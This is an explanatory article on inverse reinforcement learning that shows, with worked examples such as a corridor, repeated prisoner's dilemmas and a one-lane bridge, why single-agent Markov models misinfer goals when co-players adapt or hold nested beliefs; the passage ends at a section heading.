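# Why Single-Agent Markov Models Fail When a Demonstrator Acts Among Other Agents

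## Inferring goals from the behaviour of one agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell formulated IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to acquire skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Economists had been working on a very similar problem since the 1980s, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences, which has 360 million parameters and draws on 110 million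 Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The demonstrator is the agent being observed, and the observer is the person or program inferring its goals. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that the demonstrator acts alone in a world with fixed rules, but often other agents are present. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) introduces the subject with a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway. The car can model a driver already in the lane as someone solving a decision problem, whose preferences it has to infer. But that driver can see the merging car too, and may brake or close the gap in response. The merging car is therefore both the observer and a co-player, meaning another agent whose actions affect the demonstrator's situation.

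### The planning model

The standard model of one agent's choices over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions *a*;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function R(s, a), which may be negative, in which case it is a cost;
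- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts for less the later it comes.

A Markov transition function makes the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition function covers the uncertainty about where the ball lands, and each stroke has a cost of 1. Golf suits the model well because no opponent hits the player's ball.

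A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. To choose well, an agent has to know how good each action is once its later consequences count too. That quantity is the action value Q:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. That average depends on the transition function T, so an observer who has T wrong will also have Q wrong, even with the right reward function.

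Real demonstrators do not always take the best action, and a model in which they did would give probability zero to any path with a single slip in it. The usual remedy is the softmax policy, which picks better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator takes the best action almost every time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes such a policy as a form of noisy optimality. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, the demonstrator makes no mistakes but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. Under a particular assumption about how those influences vary, the choices look exactly like a softmax to the observer.

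### Running the model backwards

Given a goal, the planning model yields probabilities for actions. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is the likelihood, which the observer computes by solving the MDP for each goal and multiplying the softmax probabilities of the observed steps. The last term is the prior, how likely each goal seemed before the demonstrator moved. Baker and colleagues call this procedure inverse planning. A goal here is a simple reward function that penalizes each step until the demonstrator reaches a certain state. IRL is a broader term that includes methods for inferring a full reward function over all states. Many of these methods return a single best estimate, whereas inverse planning returns a probability for each candidate goal.

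For example, a demonstrator walks in a T-shaped corridor, looking for either their keys, at the end of the left arm, or their phone, at the end of the right arm. Each arm is two squares long. The demonstrator starts in the stem, one square below the junction, with one more square behind them. Each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and β = 1. The observer initially considers the two goals equally likely.

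At the junction, a demonstrator who wants the keys can reach them in two steps by going left, so Q(left) = −2. Going right or back down the stem adds two steps, one for the wrong move and one to undo it, so Q = −4 for each. The softmax gives left a probability of 0.79. For a demonstrator who wants the phone, left is one of the two wasteful moves, so its probability is 0.11.

| Observed step | Probability if the goal is the keys | Probability if the goal is the phone | P(keys) afterwards |
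|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the junction | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Left again | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The step up to the junction gives the observer no information, because it is equally sensible for both goals. The left turn is informative because it would be a poor way to fetch the phone. How informative it is depends on β. With β = 2, the turn alone would raise the probability that the goal is the keys to 0.98, and with β = 0.1, which describes a demonstrator who wanders, only to 0.55. The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had initially given the keys a probability of 0.1, the same turn at β = 1 would raise it only to 0.45.

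People's judgements follow this pattern closely. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving round a wall on a grid towards one of three marked goals, and stopped the animation at various points to ask which goal the dot was heading for. Up to the wall, the shortest paths to goals A and B were practically the same, and participants rated the two about equally likely. Once the dot had passed the wall and stepped towards one of them, participants were no longer uncertain. Unlike the corridor example, the model that fitted best in this experiment allowed the dot's goal to change along the way.

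The method has limits even when the agent acts alone. The observer must in principle solve a planning problem for every candidate goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes this as intractable outside the simplest domains. The paper also points out that softmax noise poorly explains failures caused by bad planning. In one of its examples, an agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a gem, when it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then no longer reach the gem. The paper instead models an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts, and plans again.

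### When the demonstrator cannot see everything

The demonstrator in the corridor knew where the keys were. Suppose now that the keys and phone are in closed drawers at opposite ends of the corridor, and the demonstrator does not know which drawer holds which. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation. The agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states.

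To update its belief, the agent first uses the transition function to work out which states its last action is likely to have led to. It then weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the demonstrator starts out thinking the keys are equally likely to be on the left or the right, and can tell which side a phone's ring comes from nine times in ten, a ring that seems to come from the right raises the probability that the keys are on the left from 0.5 to 0.9.

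In a POMDP, the agent's belief plays the role that the state plays in an MDP. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classical result that an agent choosing actions from its current belief alone can do as well as one that uses its entire history. But an observer cannot see the agent's belief. A demonstrator who turns left might want the keys and think they are on the left, or want the phone and think it is on the left. The observer therefore has to infer goal and belief together, and needs some idea of what the demonstrator has seen or heard. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) assumes that the demonstrator plans from the state they believe they are in and chooses actions by a softmax, then uses Bayes' rule to compute a joint probability for the goal and the whole sequence of beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal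 Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) likewise inverts a POMDP, with beliefs that assign a probability to each place an object might be.

All the beliefs in these models are about the physical world, such as which drawer or room something is in, and none are about what someone else believes.

### Several agents

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the transition function depends on everyone's actions. With two agents, it is T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). If a second person in the corridor can step into either arm and block it, the value to the demonstrator of turning left is undefined until we specify what that person will do, so counting squares is no longer enough to calculate it.

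Chess has the same structure. Rawat and Rust remark that a player's transition probabilities in chess are unknown, even though the rules are clear, because the next position depends on the opponent's move. Learning programs get round this by playing against themselves, but this doesn't show how a particular human opponent would play.

Analysts sometimes apply a single-agent model even to a game. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues, which treats the reward as known (the server wants to win the game) and infers the server's beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. The state is the score in the game and the action is the direction of the serve. The model includes the receiver only as part of the transition probabilities. This simplification is reasonable if the receiver responds to a given serve at a given score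 in much the same way throughout the match, but it becomes doubtful if the receiver starts to anticipate the server's choices.

### Two assumptions

Single-agent inference assumes that the transition function is fixed and known. This means that an action in a given state has the same chances of leading to each outcome at every step, and that the observer knows those chances. It also assumes that the modelled state contains everything the demonstrator's choice depends on apart from the goal and the noise. In a POMDP, the demonstrator's belief takes the place of the state.

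IRL papers often include the assumption about transitions in the problem definition. Arora and Doshi's general template for an IRL algorithm takes the transition function as an input, along with the recorded behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes a "time-homogeneous" MDP, meaning its transition probabilities are the same at every time step, and pools transitions from all time steps into one distribution. IRL papers usually also assume that the demonstrator knows these probabilities. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

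Inferring an agent's goal from its actions depends on knowing the rules of its environment. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a set of puzzles. Alice is on an obstacle course with three trophies behind locked doors, and she picks up a red key. In one version, a key opens only doors of its own colour, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and the gold and silver are behind a yellow one. Alice must be after the bronze. In another version, a key opens only doors of a different colour, the bronze is again behind a red door, and the gold and silver are behind a green one. Here the red key suggests that she wants the gold or the silver. An observer with the wrong rule about keys would confidently infer the wrong goal.

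Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function, though their proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. This is a concern partly because behaviour never completely determines a reward function. Rawat and Rust explain that, for any function h of the state, the demonstrator's policy stays the same if we add to each action's reward the discounted expected value of h in the next state and subtract the value of h in the current state. No amount of observation will therefore distinguish the two reward functions. Under a different transition function they generally lead to different behaviour, and an observer who picked the wrong one will make wrong predictions. A change in the transitions can also help, if the observer knows about it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing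 one agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions can determine the reward function up to a constant.

The assumption that the state is complete can fail even when the demonstrator acts alone. Someone who has to fetch the keys and then the phone will turn left at the junction on one visit and right on the next, though the corridor looks the same both times. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) deals with such demonstrators, whose actions depend on past states as well as the current one. The usual fix is to add the missing variable to the model and infer it, as Baker and colleagues did when they allowed the goal to change. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the search for such variables with a program that proposes a model of the agent's mind and then adjusts it.

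In the economists' reading, the softmax noise represents influences the observer cannot see, but the derivation requires those influences to be drawn afresh at each step, with no memory beyond the state. The noise therefore cannot stand in for a demonstrator's opinion of another person, which can persist from one step to the next. If the demonstrator turns left because they think the second person in the corridor expects them to go right, they will probably still think so at the next step, and an observer who sees only squares and footsteps will attribute the turn to the keys.

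## How an adapting co-player makes the environment nonstationary

To infer a demonstrator's goal in a Markov game, an observer has to turn the joint transition function, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), into one for the demonstrator alone. The observer does this by averaging over the co-player's possible actions, weighting each by how likely the co-player is to take it:

T_eff(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

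Here π₂ is the co-player's policy, and T_eff is the demonstrator's effective transition function. If the reward depends on both agents' actions, the same averaging gives an effective reward.

An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities do not change over time. The rules of a game can be stationary while T_eff is not, because T_eff contains the co-player's policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that other players' policies often change, which makes each agent's own transition probabilities nonstationary.

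The T-shaped corridor shows how this can affect an inference. The keys are still at the end of the left arm, but the right arm now extends two squares beyond the phone, with a spare set of keys at its end. A second person stands at the entrance to the left arm and blocks each attempt to enter it with probability *p*. A failed attempt uses one of the demonstrator's steps and leaves them at the junction.

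A demonstrator who wants keys can go left to try the short route or go right to take the clear four-step route. The short route is better when *p* is below 2/3. At *p* = 0.8, Q(left) is −4.4 and Q(right) is −4, so the demonstrator should go right. Suppose they do, with β = 1 and both goals equally likely beforehand. An observer who ignores the second person thinks the demonstrator wants the phone with probability 0.88. An observer who knows that *p* = 0.8 puts that probability at 0.56, because someone who wanted keys might well have gone the same way.

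### Fixed, reactive and learning co-players

How the observer should deal with a co-player depends on whether, and how, π₂ changes.

The simplest co-player has a fixed policy. If the second person blocks four attempts in five regardless of what has happened before, T_eff is constant and the demonstrator faces an ordinary MDP in which the second person is part of the environment. The observer can estimate *p* by counting and then apply any single-agent method.

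A reactive co-player follows a fixed rule that depends on past events. Suppose the second person blocks whichever arm the demonstrator used on their last visit. An observer who records only the present square sees the left arm sometimes open and sometimes closed, for no visible reason. If the observer adds the last arm used to the state, the transition probabilities are constant again. More generally, if the co-player has a memory *m*, acts by π₂(a₂ | s, m) and updates *m* by a fixed rule, then the pair (s, m) is Markov even though *s* alone is not.

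A co-player who learns changes their own policy over time. Suppose the second person wants to delay the demonstrator and works out where the demonstrator is going, so that *p* rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over a series of visits. A demonstrator who wants keys and tracks the change will turn left until *p* passes 2/3, then right. An observer who uses the average *p*, 0.5, calculates that left is better throughout (−3 against −4), so the later right turns look like mistakes or a change of goal. An inverse planning model that allows the goal to change, as the best-fitting one in Baker and colleagues' experiment did, would probably infer that the demonstrator had started wanting the phone.

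Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, gave formal conditions under which other learners make an agent's environment non-Markovian. An independent learner is one that does not communicate with the others. The paper introduces two concepts, divergent learning paths and the observability of the effects of others' actions, and the effective transition function shows why both matter. Take two histories, *h* and *h′*, that end in the same state *s*. The environment is non-Markovian for the demonstrator if, for some action a₁ and next state s′,

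Σ_a₂ [π₂(a₂ | s, h) − π₂(a₂ | s, h′)] T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) ≠ 0

or if the corresponding sum for rewards is not zero. The term in brackets is zero for every action if both histories leave the co-player with the same policy, in which case the paths have not diverged. The whole sum is zero if the co-player's action makes no difference to what happens next. A person who watches from a doorway and learns all the demonstrator's habits, but never steps into the corridor, therefore does no harm to a single-agent model.

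"Non-Markovian" and "nonstationary" often describe the same problem. The transition probabilities depend on the history, so they appear to drift to an observer who tracks only the time.

### Cooperating with tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the game repeats indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and the co-player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the demonstrator's previous move. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies tit-for-tat as a stationary strategy because its rule refers to past actions and not to the time. In the terms used above, it is a reactive co-player with a memory of one move.

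| Demonstrator's plan | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a partner who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 29.3 | 32 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 |

Cooperating in every round earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting once against tit-for-tat earns 5, then 0 while the partner retaliates, then 3 a round from the third round on, for a total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Defecting in every round earns 5 once and 1 a round after that, for a total of 14. A demonstrator who cares only about these payoffs will therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat every time.

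Suppose a single-agent observer with no memory in the state watches this pair cooperate in every round for a hundred rounds. The observer estimates that the partner cooperates with probability 1, and so uses the right-hand column. Defecting appears to be worth 50 and cooperating only 30, yet the demonstrator cooperates. To explain this, the observer has to add a bonus *b* to the reward for each cooperative move, and 3 + *b* exceeds 5 only if *b* is more than 2. The observer concludes that the demonstrator has a strong taste for cooperation.

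As long as the partner sticks to tit-for-tat, this mistaken reward function predicts the demonstrator's moves perfectly. But if the demonstrator meets a new partner who cooperates unconditionally, the observer will predict that the demonstrator keeps cooperating, when in fact the demonstrator will defect and collect the 50.

Adding the demonstrator's last move to the state corrects the inference. After a cooperative move, cooperating again is worth 30 and defecting 29.3. After a defection, when the partner is about to retaliate, cooperating is worth 27 and defecting 25.3. Cooperation is therefore best in both states even without a bonus. It remains best for any *b* above −0.7, so the record is compatible with a demonstrator who mildly dislikes cooperating. The discount factor also matters in this model, since a demonstrator who cared only about the payoffs would defect if it were below 2/3.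 In the one-state model, the discount factor has no effect on the choice because every action leads to the same future.

A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, however, look the same whether the partner is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. To fill in the repaired model, the observer has to know what the partner does after a defection, and this record contains no defections. Suppose the partner forgives a defection with probability *q*. Defecting then gains 2 immediately and loses 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *q*) in the next round, so it is worthwhile once *q* is above about 0.26. The partner could drift from *q* = 0 to *q* = 0.5 without changing the record, provided the demonstrator did not find out. Even a perfect record of both players' moves may therefore not determine the part of T_eff that decides whether defecting is worthwhile.

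### How co-players change, and how agents respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort co-players into those that don't adapt, those that adapt slowly (with a limit on how much their policy can change from one round to the next), and those that adapt abruptly. They also sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with that adaptation.

| Approach | What the agent assumes about the co-player | Where it breaks down |
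|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The policy is fixed | The policy changes |
| Forget | The policy drifts, so recent observations count most | Convergence guarantees may depend on the co-player learning the same way |
| Respond to target opponents | The co-player behaves in one of certain known ways | The co-player does something else |
| Learn opponent models | The co-player occasionally switches between fixed strategies, which the agent can learn | The co-player reasons about the agent |
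| Theory of mind | The co-player is modelling the agent | Basic strategies have to be specified in advance, and computation can be expensive |

The survey is about how to build agents that earn high rewards, but an observer can also read it as a list of things a demonstrator might believe. These beliefs matter because a demonstrator plans with the transition function they believe in, even if it is wrong. In one of the survey's examples, a partner cooperates at random a quarter of the time. With the payoffs above, defecting earns an average of 2 a round and cooperating 0.75, so an agent that ignores adaptation learns to defect. If the partner then switches to tit-for-tat, the agent may keep defecting and earn 1 a round, although returning to cooperation would soon earn it 3. An observer who assumed that the agent knew about the switch would infer that it dislikes cooperation, when it actually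 has ordinary preferences and an outdated model of its partner.

More recent work describes the problem similarly. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, define an agent's "perspective environment" as the game together with everyone's policies and learning rules. An agent's expected return can change even if its own policy never does. They conclude that an agent needs to use the history even when it can see the whole physical state, because the history is its evidence about the others' policies. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that nonstationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) becomes more pronounced the less agents know about each other's policies.

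Some agents now adapt within a single game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple programs. Each program was defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks were not told which opponent they faced and had to infer its strategy from its moves. A network trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent and settle on a best response within the game. Its parameters stay fixed during a game, so it adapts only by processing the growing record of moves, which is called in-context learning.

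The researchers then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking a larger share of the reward. Its moves served partly to influence its partner's later behaviour. An observer who treated the partner's rate of cooperation as fixed would miss this and have to attribute the moves to some preference, as in the tit-for-tat example. When two extorting networks trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Networks trained on the full mixture of opponents also ended up cooperating, but those trained without the simple programs, or with information about who the opponent was, ended up defecting.

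A frozen network of this kind is technically a reactive co-player, because it follows a fixed rule from histories to moves. But its memory is the whole game so far. Before the last of 100 rounds there are 4⁹⁹ possible histories, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, whereas tit-for-tat needs only the other player's last move, which has two possible values. Adding the network's memory to the state would restore the Markov property, but no observer could solve the resulting MDP by listing its states.

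Adaptation can also be fast relative to the amount of data an observer is likely to have. *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that plays Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with new partners. In tests of 50 episodes per partner, the agent improved within the first 15 and then maintained its performance. Anyone inferring a partner's preferences from all 50 episodes would be mixing data from a changing environment with data from a mostly stable one.

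### Demonstrators who are still learning

If the co-player adapts, the demonstrator will often have to adapt too. This is a further problem for standard IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator has already found a nearly optimal policy. Several methods infer a reward function from a demonstrator who is still learning, using assumptions about how the demonstrator learns.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, credit Jacq and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2019. Jacq and colleagues assumed that the learner's policy improves at every step. Ramponi and colleagues object that human learning includes mistakes and setbacks. They assume instead that the learner adjusts the parameters θ of their policy in the direction that increases expected return fastest, which may sometimes make performance worse. They also assume that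 the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. Each learning step then satisfies

θ_t+1 − θ_t = α_t ∇ψ_t ω

where ψ_t is the expected discounted total of each feature under the current policy, ∇ψ_t describes how those totals change with θ, and α_t is the size of the step. The observer estimates the policies and ∇ψ_t from the learner's behaviour, and finds the weights and step sizes that best account for the changes in policy.

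They tested the method on a grid with five regions, each with its own reward, with learners running four different algorithms. The method recovered the weights for all four, including those that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a gradient learner and needed more learning steps for two of the others.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) represents the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. It still assumes gradient learning, with a small learning rate known to the observer, and that the observer sees every state and action. Because the policy changes slowly, the method bundles *B* consecutive trajectories and treats them as if they came from one policy. A larger bundle gives more data but mixes policies that differ more. If the policy changes by at most ε from one trajectory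 to the next, the error bound includes a term 4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, each extra trajectory adds 36ε to the bound, so bundling helps only when the drift is very slow. An observer estimating a drifting co-player's policy faces the same trade-off.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn under two assumptions weaker than knowing the learning algorithm. One is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then recover the best action in each state by guessing whatever the learner did there last time, but cannot in general recover anything more. The proof of this limit uses a learner who takes the same action every time. This behaviour is consistent both with a reward for that action alone and with equal rewards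 for all actions, so no observer can be close to the truth in both cases.

The other assumption is that the learner follows a softmax policy based on estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can then infer differences in reward from how often the learner chooses the worse actions. If a learner with β = 1 chooses one option 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the difference in reward is about ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This calculation requires knowing β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error goes to zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough, but they acknowledge that the softmax model does not capture the limits of human rationality.

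All these methods assume a fixed environment. The softmax result requires the learner's estimates to converge to a fixed set of action values, which does not exist while a co-player keeps changing. Ramponi and colleagues' method might be less affected by a changing co-player, although they did not test this. It estimates ∇ψ_t from recorded behaviour and does not take a transition function as an input. If the co-player's policy is roughly constant within each batch of data, and the learner treats the co-player as part of the environment, the equation above should still hold at each step. It would not hold for a learner that tries to influence how the co-player learns, as the extorting networks do.

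The definition of regret also depends on whether the co-player reacts. The usual definition holds the co-player's moves fixed and asks how much better the learner could have done with a different action. Someone who cooperates with tit-for-tat then has a regret of 2 points in every round, because the partner was cooperating and defection would have scored 5 instead of 3. The single-agent observer explained this same gap by inferring a preference for cooperation. For problems with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use policy regret, which replays the whole episode under the alternative policy. In a replay, tit-for-tat would have retaliated against defection, so consistent cooperation involves almost no regret.

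### When a single-agent model is good enough

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues state that if the other agents are not learning, for example because they follow a fixed random policy, the environment is Markovian and single-agent learning algorithms suffice. To infer the demonstrator's goal, the observer must also know the other agents' policies or be able to estimate them, including in situations the demonstrator avoids.

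A single-agent model can also work when co-players adapt, if the demonstrator has too little influence on them to prompt a response. A single traveller's choice of road hardly changes the traffic, so other drivers have nothing to react to. This is probably part of why the route-preference model built on Google Maps trips works as well as it does. The merging car, by contrast, is modelling a driver who is reacting to it.

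Slow drift is harmless if it does not change which option is best, or by how much. In the corridor, *p* can rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and going left will still be best for a demonstrator who wants keys. Against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, *q* can rise from 0 to 0.2 and cooperation will still pay, but a much smaller rise in *q*, from 0.25 to 0.27, would reverse the demonstrator's best choice. An observer therefore cannot tell from the size of the drift alone whether it matters, and should check how close the demonstrator's options are in value. With a softmax demonstrator the effect is gradual, because action probabilities shift with action values.

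The demonstrator may also ignore the co-player's adaptation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of theory and algorithms, reports that agents that assume a stationary environment may fail to converge, except in special settings, but can perform satisfactorily in practice. An observer inferring such an agent's goals should use the stationary model the agent plans with, even if that model is wrong.

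Finally, whether a single-agent model is good enough depends on what the observer wants it for. A model fitted to the demonstrator's past behaviour may predict very well what they will do with the same partner, as it did in the tit-for-tat example. Predicting their behaviour with a different partner, or helping them get what they want, requires the right reward function.

### Is nonstationarity only missing state?

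One could object that the environment isn't really nonstationary, because a learning co-player also follows some rule. If the state included the co-player's current policy and everything used to update it, the transition probabilities would be fixed, and the demonstrator would again face an MDP. On this view, the observer has left a variable out of the state, as with the person who fetches the keys on one visit and the phone on the next.

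The objection is mathematically correct, and some models work this way. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the active Markov game, in which each agent's policy changes by an update function that is itself Markovian. Because the updates depend on what everyone does, each agent's actions can influence the others' future policies. *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) describes how the policies can settle into a repeating cycle, so that the joint distribution over states and policies becomes stationary even though the policies keep changing. An observer who knew the update functions could treat a learning co-player much like one playing tit-for-tat.

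The observer and the demonstrator rarely know the co-player's policy or the rule that updates it, because neither can see them directly. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), an agent that cannot see everything should in principle keep a belief about both the state and the other agents' policies, or equivalently their histories, to recover a Markovian signal. Adding the co-player's hidden policy and update rule to the state therefore turns the MDP into something like a POMDP. The demonstrator now acts on a belief about the co-player, and the observer has to infer that belief along with the demonstrator's goal.

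The missing variable can also take a very large number of values. Choi and colleagues developed hidden-mode MDPs for environments such as elevator systems, where conditions change over the course of a day or week. These models have a small number of hidden "modes", each with its own transition probabilities, and switches between them are infrequent. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) argues that they are poorly suited to co-players that learn, because every combination of the other agents' policies would be a separate mode. The number of modes would be enormous, and the environment might switch between them constantly. A hidden-mode model makes sense if the co-player is known to switch between a few familiar strategies.

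Co-players pose a further difficulty that elevators do not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that other agents form beliefs about an agent to predict what it will do. The missing state may therefore include the co-player's model of the demonstrator. To predict the co-player, the demonstrator has to consider what the co-player expects from them, which may in turn depend on what the co-player thinks the demonstrator believes.

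Meulemans and colleagues show that prediction is still possible when agents are predicting each other. A Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth in a changing environment, without any Markov or stationarity assumption, if its initial hypotheses include the true one. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy when the true hypothesis describes another agent making the same kind of predictions. The researchers construct idealised agents that satisfy it with hypotheses covering every computable universe, but an observer with a finite computer and a few hours of recorded behaviour has to use a much smaller set.

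Tit-for-tat's only model of the demonstrator is a record of their last move, so it responds to a defection the same way whether the demonstrator defected out of greed, by accident, or because they expected to be betrayed. A human partner might forgive an accidental defection but punish a greedy one, in which case the demonstrator would have to consider how the partner will interpret a defection.

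## Why choices come to depend on beliefs about other agents' beliefs

The second way another agent breaks the single-agent model is that the demonstrator has to plan around what a partner believes. This problem can arise in one encounter between strangers, even if nobody learns anything and no probability changes over time.

### Two drivers and a narrow bridge

Two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each has to go or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table lists the demonstrator's reward first.

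| | Co-player waits | Co-player goes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator goes | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Demonstrator waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let *w* be the probability that the demonstrator assigns to the co-player waiting. Going is worth 3w − 10(1 − w) = 13w − 10, and waiting is worth 1 − w. The demonstrator should therefore go only if *w* is above 11/14, or about 0.79. The co-player faces the same choice. If they assign probability *g* to the demonstrator going, waiting is worth *g* and going is worth 3 − 13g, so they should wait only if *g* is above 3/14, or about 0.21.

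If the co-player chooses sensibly, *w* is the probability that *g* exceeds 3/14. The demonstrator's choice thus depends on a nested belief, meaning a belief about another agent's belief. More generally, for a single encounter,

Q(s, a₁) = Σ_b₂ μ(b₂) Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s, b₂) R(s, a₁, a₂)

where b₂ is the co-player's belief and μ is the demonstrator's probability distribution over what that belief might be. Two demonstrators with the same reward function R in the same state *s* can have different values of Q because they have different μ.

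Suppose Mira and Theo both use the bridge and have the rewards in the table. Mira thinks nine in ten oncoming drivers expect a car from her side to go, so her *w* is 0.9, and going is worth 1.7 to her and waiting 0.1. Theo thinks only six in ten expect it, so his *w* is 0.6, and going is worth −2.2 to him and waiting 0.4. Mira goes and Theo waits, even though each sees the same empty bridge and the same car at the far end.

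An observer who models only the physical state will estimate one value of *w* for both Mira and Theo. Suppose oncoming drivers wait 80 per cent of the time, and the observer knows every reward except the penalty C that each driver assigns to a crash. In the observer's model, going beats waiting by 2.2 − 0.2C. Mira's real margin in favour of going is 1.6, which gives C = 3. Theo's is −2.6, which gives C = 24. The observer concludes that Theo minds a crash eight times as much as Mira does, when the true penalty is 10 for both. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences in value, so the two wrong penalties reproduce both drivers' behaviour exactly, and watching more crossings will not reveal the mistake.

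Telling Theo how often oncoming drivers wait would reveal the observer's mistake. With β = 1, Theo waits at 93 per cent of his crossings. If someone tells him that four in five oncoming drivers wait, his rate should fall to 45 per cent. The observer expects no change, having assumed that Theo already knew this.

An observer who treats *w* as an ordinary belief about the environment, like the tennis server's belief about where to aim, can predict whether Theo goes or waits, but not what he will do to change *w*. Suppose sounding his horn reduces his payoff by 0.1. The horn moves neither car, but if he thinks the other driver will hear it and conclude that he is coming, his *w* might rise to 0.9. Going would then be worth 1.6 after subtracting the 0.1, compared with 0.4 for waiting in silence. If he can see that the other driver is wearing headphones, he gains nothing by sounding the horn.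 An observer who leaves out the other driver's beliefs can explain Theo's use of the horn only by assuming that he likes the noise.

Nested beliefs don't matter if either agent's best action is the same whatever the other does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whichever move the other player makes, so a demonstrator who cares only about the payoffs defects regardless of what anyone believes. Nested beliefs also don't matter on the bridge if the co-player's car has broken down, because it will stay put whatever the demonstrator does.

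### The regress and Harsanyi's types

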